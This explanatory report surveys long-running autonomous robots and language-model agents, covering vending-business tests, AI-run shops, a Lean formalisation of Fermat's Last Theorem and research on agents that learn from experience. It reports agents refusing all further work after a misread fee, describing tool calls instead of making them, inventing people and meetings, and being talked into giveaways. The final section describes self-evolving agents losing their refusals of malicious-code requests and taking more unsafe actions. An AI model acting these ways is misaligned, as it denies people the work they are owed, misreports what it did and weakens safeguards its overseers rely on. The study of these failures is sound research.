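In the offices, the robot sorted people's walking paths into classes every night. If someone's path the next day fitted none of them, the robot approached and asked the person to use a card reader. Its F1 score for predicting a path's class from the first fifth of the path rose from 0.29 after one week of data to 0.53 after five weeks. The share of paths it recognised doubled, although its precision fell slightly. In each case, the designers had decided beforehand what the robot would learn and what it would use the knowledge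 for.

As far as the figures show, a fixed list of recovery actions kept the runs going. A robot that couldn't find a path waited and tried again, then reversed the way it had come, then asked people nearby for help. If its bumper touched something, a hardware switch stopped the motors until somebody pushed the robot clear. In the two 2015 deployments, 900 recovery attempts succeeded, about 14 a day, and 1,388 failed, often several in a row over the same obstacle. On carpet, driving the motors harder worked in only 16 of 263 attempts. Any of the 900 problems could have ended a run if the robot had not recovered. Passers-by solved some of them, so the robot that ran for 28 days without an expert still had help from other people.

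In 2014, most runs ended because the team's own software crashed or locked up, and the designers rewrote parts of it before the next deployments. Of the seven runs that ended in 2015, one ended because a decorator switched off the robot, two because of bugs in the team's software, and four because of hardware or software from outside the team. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Hawes and colleagues don't attribute any of the seven endings to the robot failing to learn a change in the building.

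### Measuring the time between interventions

*AutoInspect* (2024) describes a walking robot that inspected a research facility for 49 days in 2023. People intervened 25 times, or about once every two days. But the robot made only two short tours each weekday and was active for 13 hours in total, so they intervened about once per half-hour of activity. The longest period without a serious intervention was 14 days. Serious interventions included telling the robot where it was and restarting its navigation software, which are jobs for an operator.

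The four CoBots, another group of indoor robots, covered about 1,006 km over three years, far more than the STRANDS robots. They did so in 3,199 runs that averaged less than half an hour, because they couldn't recharge themselves. The STRANDS robots ran for longer without interruption.

Total system lifetime comes closest to measuring independence from designers, but it doesn't measure that alone, because the count resets whether an expert rewrites a program or only restarts it after a crash.

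### The Remote Agent experiment

In May 1999, NASA put software called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology. The software was in control for only 35 hours, so we can learn little about endurance from the experiment, but more about testing.

Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe three parts:

- The planner turned goals into a timetable. One goal was to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position, which required photographs of asteroids. The planner's model of the spacecraft specified that the camera had to point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner scheduled a turn first.
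- The executive broke each task into commands and checked their effects. If a device had to stay on and went off, the executive switched it on again.
- The diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared the commands with the sensor readings and looked for a combination of working and broken parts that would explain them. It could then suggest a repair or a way round the fault.

Remote Agent made new plans for new situations, but it used models that engineers had written before the experiment and did not learn new ones. Bernard and colleagues expected its behaviour to be predictable "within an envelope", like that of a conventional fault-handling program.

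Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 on a Monday morning. When engineers simulated a camera that was stuck on, it made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera would use. At seven the next morning, with 70% of the objectives complete, the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command to turn off the ion engine, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Two processes in the software's executive were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce.

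*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains that researchers had found the same kind of error two years earlier, in 1997. They had used a model checker, a program that goes through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software, and found five errors in one part of the executive. In one of them, a monitoring routine checked for changes and, if there were none, went to sleep until the next signal. If a signal arrived after the check but before the routine was asleep, the routine missed it and stayed asleep. The fix was to prevent anything else from running between those two steps. The failure in flight had the same pattern but was in a different part of the code, which the 1997 check had not covered. Checking more code would have taken a lot of work, since building a model of about 3,000 lines had taken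 12 person-weeks.

Ordinary tests had missed the error too. JPL reports about 3,000 runs on Earth without it. If an error has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each run, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tests were therefore good evidence that the error would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, but only under conditions like those tested, and the testers hadn't anticipated the timing that occurred in flight.

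Long operation makes rare faults matter more. Suppose a fault occurs at random about once in 1,000 hours. A 300-hour test has a 74% chance of missing it, but a system that runs for a year will almost certainly encounter it. Other faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. In *AutoInspect*, heat gradually built up and slowed the processor, which exposed a bug in the software that estimated the robot's position.

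The ground team used low-level commands to collect information from the blocked executive, then interrupted the experiment. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the cause. They wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the fault seemed very unlikely to recur. On Friday the team gave Remote Agent a six-hour scenario, in which it achieved the remaining objectives. The designers had diagnosed the fault, but the only intervention was the kind an operator makes, giving new goals to unchanged software. The risk was acceptable because a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, would disable the whole experiment.

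Technical success didn't guarantee acceptance. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster".

### What Mars rovers decide for themselves

Hawes and colleagues describe Opportunity as having been autonomous on Mars for over ten years. The rover lasted almost 15 years, but it and its twin, Spirit, used the first Martian self-driving system for about 5% of their driving, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Opportunity's long life is therefore weak evidence for autonomy.

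Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, broke Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026, having driven 45.22 km. It photographs the ground as it moves, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and picks a path between waypoints that people have chosen. JPL says the rover used this system, AutoNav, to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of the distance. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for steering. Up to December 2025, the rover drove 75% of its distance in a mode that lets it find its own way around obstacles, and 23% in a mode that follows the path sent from Earth whatever its images show.

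Software can also choose some targets for the rover's laser, using criteria set by scientists, but people choose where to drill. In March 2025, engineers noted that a rock was rougher than their guidelines allowed, but the scientists wanted to drill it badly enough to try. The drill's stabilisers slipped and the attempt failed.

Since October 2023, Perseverance has also scheduled much of its own day. It previously followed a fixed timetable with generous margins, because an activity that overran could drain the battery. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains the On Board Planner that replaced this timetable. People send a list of activities with priorities, permitted times, battery limits and rules about which activity must follow which. The planner takes the activities in order of priority, puts each into a slot that satisfies the rules, and never goes back to look for a better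 arrangement. If a drive finishes early, the rover can start the next activity or go to sleep sooner.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. People were still closely involved. By December 2025, the planner had worked through over 400 plans from Earth in over 700 Martian days, or roughly one every two days.

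Engineers tested the rover's planner against 154 requirements before its release and resolved 57 anomalies. A month after the planner took over, the mission went back to the fixed timetable for about three weeks during a solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication. The operators used the more predictable system when the rover was closest to working without people, though perhaps only because the planner was still new.

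### Redesign from Earth

AutoNav was originally limited to slopes of 16 degrees or less. This was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but in March 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground and could not use AutoNav for two months. A team on Earth changed its limits, its command sequences and some of its code. More changes followed in a software release that the rover began using in August 2025. The terrain was outside the conditions that the designers expected, and they adapted the system themselves.

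The distinction between operators and designers is less clear on a rover than in an office, because the drivers who normally operate a rover can also change its standing safety rules. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that it often couldn't measure its own movement from its photographs. It failed 34 times in one 75-metre stretch, which was 42% of all such failures in the mission up to then. Its drivers switched off the rule that stopped the rover after a failure and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover should still be able to free itself after its wheels had turned that far without moving it forward.

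Designers can also introduce faults. After engineers changed settings to prevent abrupt braking, the steering motors began to stop with errors on harmless ground. The software had stopped monitoring the motors too soon, and changing the settings again fixed the problem.

Curiosity, the older rover still working on Mars, received 13 small emergency patches in its first ten years, about one every nine months. Perseverance has had one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute the lower rate partly to greater caution, since NASA needed Perseverance to still be working when a later mission came to collect its samples, so the lower rate doesn't show that Perseverance needs less repair. It has needed a robotics team of up to 60 engineers, and when wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the mission suspended operations for 12 days.

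Recent changes let the rover do more by itself. In February 2026, it first completed a full procedure for finding its position by comparing its photographs with a map made from orbit. This should eventually allow drives of a kilometre or more under a single plan. Some bits in the ageing memory of the processor used for this job flip at random, so engineers wrote software to avoid the known bad areas, and the rover repeats the calculation until two answers agree. The first time, one attempt failed and the next two matched.

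In December 2025, a language model planned drives on Mars for the first time. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's Claude used orbital images and slope data to choose waypoints for drives of 210 and 246 metres. Claude did this on Earth, taking over part of the human planners' work, and engineers checked the commands on a simulated rover before sending them. Perseverance still chose its own path between the waypoints. Its drivers use a reconstruction of such a drive to see why it chose one path over the others, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains, and they can explain the path afterwards more easily than they can predict it.

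### Narrow learning and open-ended adaptation

These machines kept working without open-ended adaptation. The STRANDS robots learned only about routes, audiences and walking paths, while Remote Agent and Perseverance's planner made new plans using fixed methods. All of them could fall back on something safe, such as asking for help, handing over control or stopping, but they needed people to deal with more serious problems.

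Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, give more weight to learning. They believe that robots must be able to learn on site, especially if their environment changes or they have to cross several different ones. Perseverance's experience partly supports this view, because a fixed limit on slopes kept the rover from driving itself for two months. But the rover survived and its drivers could still direct it, so the limit reduced only its performance. The case for learning would have been much stronger if nobody had been there to raise the limit or plan a path.

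The cases show that a mostly fixed design can last if people repair it. They can't show that open-ended adaptation would have failed, since nobody ran a more adaptive robot in the same places. Newer projects are more ambitious. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), for example, cites ABot-Claw, a proposed foundation for "persistent, cooperative, and self-evolving robotic agents".

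These cases are typical in some ways. Much of the research cited in the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) is about helping robots recognise places as seasons pass and objects move. Those robots, too, learn about one thing within a fixed design. Ordinary software faults are also common elsewhere. *Sobi* (2021) reports a 16-day test in which a service robot travelled 66.6 km and most errors came from the developers' own software. But Hawes and colleagues say that other projects had only one or two of the features that STRANDS combined, such as several services in one robot and weeks of continuous running. NASA is also unusual in keeping dozens of engineers on call, which few robot owners can do.

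More learning would not necessarily have made the STRANDS runs longer, because even a robot with complete information about its building would have stopped when a cable or a USB driver failed. For these faults, Hawes and colleagues suggest spare components and software that can switch to them while the robot is running.

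## What happens when language-model agents are left to work for weeks or months?

Over a long job, a language-model agent can end up without an accurate record of what has happened and what it was doing. Unlike a robot, it has no bumper or motor that can break, and if its computer fails, an operator can restart it on another one.

### How an agent carries on from day to day

The model itself retains nothing between steps. At each step, a program sends it its standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the history of the job so far. The model responds with an action, such as an email to a supplier. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the history and sends the longer text back to start the next step. This loop can go on for months, but the history soon outgrows the model's context window.

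Some designers cut the oldest messages. Others have the model replace them with a summary, which is called compaction. Many also give the agent a notebook, a file it can read and rewrite, which remains when the history is shortened.

The weights stay frozen throughout, but the text that the model receives keeps changing. Apart from some randomness, what the agent does on day 100 depends on four things:

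action = *f*(weights, standing instructions, notes and summaries, recent events)

Only the first two come from the designers. The agent writes the third itself, so it can drift even when its surroundings stay the same. A false sentence in its notes affects every later decision that relies on it, including what to write next. Changes to its memory can also make the agent better with practice, or less safe.

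### Vending-Bench and its breakdowns

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is meant to measure whether agents stay coherent over a long job, separately from whether they can do difficult work. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each task is easy, so an agent that fails after 100 days has probably not met a problem that was too hard for it.

An agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for a vending machine with 12 slots. It had to find wholesalers, order by email and set prices. It also had to instruct a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to fill the machine and collect the cash. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula based on price, weather and the day of the week determined sales. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of history (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), but it had three kinds of notebook with no set size limit.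 A run lasted for up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person did the job once, for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of session) |
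| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average by far, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked stock and daily sales systematically and found that more people bought drinks at weekends.

Most of the breakdowns began when an agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the date given in a supplier's email, although they would only arrive later that day. The agent told its helper to stock them, and the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents tended to look for a larger explanation. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. In its worst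 run, o3-mini described its tool calls for about 1,300 messages instead of making them.

The robots in the STRANDS project had a fixed list of recovery actions, and the first was to wait and try again. The language-model agents had to invent their own recoveries, and each wrong explanation became part of the history they read at the next step. The system drifted even though its environment had hardly changed.

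Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its 30,000-token memory had filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. These results are good evidence that growing input was not the whole cause, because the input stops growing once the memory is full, but they are weaker evidence against forgetting. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped only after the memory had filled, which is when an agent starts to lose its old messages. The agents' notebooks might have made up for that loss, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread any of them.

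The models in this test are long out of date, and later ones are less likely to break down over a late delivery. Errors such as acting on a wrong record or failing to look up a correct one have persisted longer.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic moved the test to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while Andon's staff did the physical work. Claudius had a notebook because, according to Anthropic, the shop's full history would have been too long for its context window.

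The shop lost money. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers for a while to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Staff repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one of them pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all the shop's customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

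On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after its notes recorded a fictitious meeting with Anthropic's security team, in which it was told that somebody had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. The false note seems to have helped, though nobody could have relied on it to do so. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended.

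Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that December that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared in a second phase. The designers had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had given Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a display of each item's cost.

One of the additions was a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it refused more than 100, so it must have approved over 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the manager. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the manager had many of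 the same weaknesses as the agent it supervised. On some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. The designers eventually stopped this by changing the instructions.

The designers did more good with a checklist that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products. In the first phase, it had replied with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. With the checklist, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which is fair here because Claudius could forget a lesson within days, but a rule in its standing instructions was present at every step.

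Claudius remained easy to mislead. An employee persuaded it that a colleague had won an election for chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. It was also willing to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. When Anthropic gave a version of the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

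Project Vend therefore provides good evidence about what designers can repair but little about what happens without them. The designers changed the models, tools and instructions throughout, and the customers, who were Anthropic's staff, grew tired of asking for discounts. Nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement, or how the shop would have done if its designers had left the first version alone.

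### A shop and a café

Andon Labs next signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras.

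Andon Market opened in April 2026. Its early problems included excess candle orders, reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and mistakes in the staff schedule, reported in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely. By September, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes, the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the tokens that Luna used. At that average rate, the remaining money would run out in about spring 2027, nearly two years before the lease ends, although some of the early spending was on opening the shop and won't recur.

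Losses alone don't show that the agent has become less coherent over time, because many new shops lose money and Andon has no second shop with a human manager for comparison. The staff's accounts are more informative. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and still had it in storage, but it lost track of the policy and nothing prompted it to look. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the employee's contract. Andon's staff finally asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out.

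Other corrections don't seem to last either. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk still thought Luna was a decent manager, particularly when employees needed time off.

The shop has been open for months, but with its designers at Andon Labs available to help. Luna told Sherwood News that it had a board of advisers there who helped with certain things. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna approving orders and schedule changes without asking anyone but referring a broken checkout tool to the board. Repairing Luna's tools is designer intervention, unlike telling Luna to search its memory, which is an operator's job because it changes nothing in the system.

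Andon also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent named Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. According to Fortune (2026), these businesses have a lead agent and several others under it that handle buying, customers and deliveries. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona got the permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes for a menu without tomatoes. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because Mona loses track of old orders once they drop out of it.

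In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that went on setup costs, but the café's finances had not improved much by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

### AutoVend, a longer test without designers

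Real shops are hard to compare because each runs only once, in a different location, and people intervene. In October 2026, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) returned to simulation with current models and a larger business. An agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, universities, housing, hotels, sports venues and offices for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan, empty machines and a catalogue of 1,372 products. It is told in its instructions that no human will prompt it, approve a plan or point out a mistake.

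Goods reach a shared warehouse about three days after the agent orders them. Stocking them on a shelf requires a visit, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day regardless of how much is done. Storage costs money, products expire after 30 or 90 days, and the agent is fined 1,000 yuan for selling an expired one. The score is the agent's net assets at the end, which are its cash plus the cost price of all unexpired stock.

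The simulated customers are based on six months of records from 99 real machines, which sold 220,128 items. Shi and colleagues tested their model of demand on eight weeks of sales that they had not used to build it. The model predicted total sales to within 0.7%. For a single machine in a single week, its errors came to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that used the average of the previous four weeks. They had no data to check how customers respond to prices and weather, so those parts of the model are assumptions.

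An agent's conversation continues from day to day and is compacted when it gets too long, but its 6,000-character notebook survives unchanged. The notebook has room for 300 characters per machine, or about four per product. The agent can look up past sales figures in a database, but it needs the notebook to record conclusions, such as which products to stop ordering.

The most important comparison is with a program that uses no language model. It relies on a standard rule for perishable goods, the newsvendor rule, which sets the chance of having enough stock at

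chance of having enough = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

where *u* is the profit lost on each missing unit and *o* is the loss on each unit left over. If a snack earns 3 yuan when somebody buys it and costs 1 yuan when nobody does, the right chance is 75%. With estimated demand of 40 a week and a typical deviation of 10, the program would aim for about 47. It recalculates demand and its variability from the last 30 days, restocks each site weekly, chooses products according to what has sold, and adjusts prices by trials that compare gross profit.

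Like the program in the bakery example, this program changes its estimates as evidence comes in, but its method for changing them stays as its designers wrote it. This is bounded adaptation, so AutoVend compares two adaptive systems, one that can revise a few numbers and one that can revise any part of its plan.

Each of five models had three runs.

| | Average final net assets (yuan) | Variation between runs | Actions and queries per run |
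|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 11% | 3,950 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | 1.1% | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 11% | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 20% | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11% | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 46% | 517 |

Variation here means the standard deviation as a share of the average. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, whereas every model in Vending-Bench had runs that derailed. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule-based program, and it did so in all three of its runs.

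If anything, this comparison understates how much more the language models vary than the rule-based program. The models' three runs used the same simulated world and random seed, so the differences come from the agents' own decisions and the sales that followed from them. The rule-based program would repeat itself exactly under those conditions, and its 1.1% variation comes from runs with three different seeds. But three runs are very few for measuring variation. If results follow a bell curve, a measured 11% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 6% to 69%.

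The figures also show that predictability depends on what the owner wants to know. The rule-based program is the better choice for an owner who wants to know the final balance to within a few thousand yuan. An owner who only wants to end with more than 211,000 yuan has a better chance with GPT-6.1 Sol. Its exact result is much harder to forecast, but its average is almost three standard deviations above that amount.

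GPT-6.1 Sol led despite having by far the largest gap between its prices and the best ones Shi and colleagues could find. Just moving its chosen products between sites would have improved its assortment by about 7%, compared with under 3% for the rule-based program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing and priced well, but left its machines completely empty on a quarter of occasions.

GPT-6.1 Sol also cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The reported returns per dollar imply costs of roughly $240 and $3 a run. Even $240 is under 1% of what GPT-6.1 Sol earned. Mona's tokens can cost more than the café takes in a day, mainly because it has so few customers.

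Shi and colleagues compared agents' performance on days 16 to 45 with days 136 to 165, when an agent that learns from experience should do better. Net assets grew more slowly in the later period, both on average for each of the five models and in 13 of the 15 individual runs. Several agents had still improved in particular respects, such as waste or pricing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, earned more gross profit but spent most of the gain on storage and visits.

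This doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. Shi and colleagues say the comparison can't isolate the effect of experience, because the season and the agents' stock had also changed by the second period. The simulation starts on 1 January, so the first period falls in winter and the second in May and June, and weather and holidays affect demand.

Failures to learn are easier to see in the records of individual runs. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units in total. It corrected the mistake by sending all three to one machine. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way. Between days 136 and 169, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times. One of the products had sold nothing in that period, and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it when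 the agent ordered another 80. In another Kimi K3 run, the simulator rejected all 49 items in a restocking plan because the agent had checked the total stock rather than the stock of each product.

These cases resemble Claudius's discounts and Luna's coaster. The agent can correct an error once it sees the feedback, but it doesn't turn the correction into a rule that it follows the next week. Shi and colleagues caution that they chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. All their results come from one simulated environment. They recommend testing whether agents do better when forced to check the state of the business or to keep lasting rules.

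### Work that a computer can check

Some agents have produced excellent results over long periods when a computer could check each piece of the work. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in 1995, but the agents wrote out every step in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run from 7 to 17 August. In those 11 days, the agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

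The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the agents were moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. To find its next task, an agent could look up which statements still needed a proof instead of having to remember. During the run, Peng only gave occasional instructions about priorities, which is an operator's role, but moving the agents to Prove2Me was designer intervention.

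Lean's checking of the proofs matters as much as the tree. Suppose each of the 29,500 theorems had a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a mistake. Without a checker, the chance of a proof with no mistakes would be 0.999²⁹⁵⁰⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. Lean would catch the mistakes, and the agents would have to redo about 30 theorems. An agent in a shop gets feedback too, but it is slow and noisy. A bad order for gloves doesn't produce an error message, and disappointing sales may be due to the price, the weather or chance.

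In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that a team of one leader and 999 helper agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or directions from a researcher. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes, and a program sent the leader 19 reminders of the time remaining. They used a third as many tokens as the earlier team, and their proof was a seventh as long. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. They had no internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran.

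Thorough tests give software projects a similar advantage. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can build the core of the Linux operating system. Tests are a weaker check than Lean, because a program can pass them all and still contain errors.

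These projects demonstrate endurance more than adaptation, because the rules of arithmetic didn't change during the 11 days. By September, an agent in a shop has to replace some of what it knew in April, and no checker can identify which parts are out of date.

### Time horizons and always-on products

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned expert review, judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. The Fermat proof, Andon Market, AutoVend and the models behind their best results all came later.

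The most common measure of progress is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in 2025. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve to an AI model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025, METR estimated the best model's horizon at about an hour. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

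A time horizon measures the size of a task in human working time, not how long an agent can run. A model with a one-day horizon may finish a day-long task in 20 minutes. One also cannot extend the figure to longer jobs by simple arithmetic. If failures occurred at a constant rate and each one was final, a model with a horizon of one working day would complete a 20-day job with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. Luna, however, kept a shop open for months because most of its mistakes were not final. Someone could return the candles or put them on a shelf, and the shop opened again the next day. For long-term operation, the harm an error does and the chance of noticing it can matter more than the horizon.

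The February judgement is therefore only partly out of date. Agents can work for days towards a result that a computer can check, and in simulation they can run a business for half a year without going bankrupt. In AutoVend, one current model outperformed a well-designed rule. But the agents that have run real shops for months lose money and depend on people to repair their tools and remind them of their own policies.

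Companies are nonetheless selling agents that run continuously. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform of persistent agents with access to email, telephone and banking, which it says can run any company without people. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* describes how Cognition's software agent Devin can watch a company's message channel or live systems and start work on a problem before anyone asks. Cognition's Silas Alberti expects 90% of agent sessions to begin this way within a year or two, though Alberti is describing the firm's own product. These agents are always on for their users, but their makers can still replace the model or rewrite the instructions at any time.

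## Does a system that learns from experience keep the behaviour and goals it was released with?

Claudius and Luna repeated their mistakes because they retained little of what they learned. An agent that learns from experience may get better at its job, but learning can also weaken behaviour that its designers relied on at release, such as refusing to write malicious software. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such harmful changes "misevolution". They looked for it in four parts of self-evolving agents: the model's weights, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, which is the sequence of steps an agent follows to do a task.

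### Four ways for an agent to change

In the Absolute-Zero training method, a model sets itself programming problems and solves them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, and the method rewards correct solutions and problems of a useful difficulty. Shao and colleagues compared four versions of the Qwen2.5 model before and after this training. On 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four. The two versions specialised in programming refused nearly a third of requests for malicious code before the training, and 0.6% and 5% after it.

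The practice problems contained nothing openly harmful. But the training rewarded working code and never rewarded a refusal, so it didn't discourage a model from becoming more willing to write whatever anyone asked for. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow and wears off easily, but that can't fully explain the results, because some of these models were base versions, which haven't been through the stage of training that teaches a model to refuse.

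Shao and colleagues found a similar loss of caution in SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks built around its own recent failures. In a test of 140 risky situations, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites the share rose from 18% to 71%, but on CAPTCHA tests it fell from 44% to 12.5%. Each category had only about 14 cases, so the overall rise is more reliable than either of these changes. They compare the loss of caution to catastrophic forgetting.

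An agent can also change while its weights stay frozen. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had succeeded. With those notes in its context, the agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Successes rose less than refusals fell because the scoring also has grades for irrelevant, faulty and incomplete code.

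In another memory experiment, seven models received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback each action received. The records led one medical agent to reassure a user who had been shot and to suggest deep breathing. About 72% of the models' answers were unsafe with the records, and none were unsafe without them. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, so the figure measures how readily the models follow a misleading pattern, not how often such patterns arise. But one did arise unprompted in a simulation of 100 customer conversations, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Its safety score, which had been stable, collapsed at round 60.

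The tool experiments gave agents two similar jobs in a row. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack an archive, save it as a tool, and then be given a malicious archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 pairs of jobs, 65.5% of the second jobs went wrong, either because the saved tool was insecure or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Shao and colleagues don't compare this with agents that write a new program each time, so the figure doesn't show how much of the danger comes from reuse.

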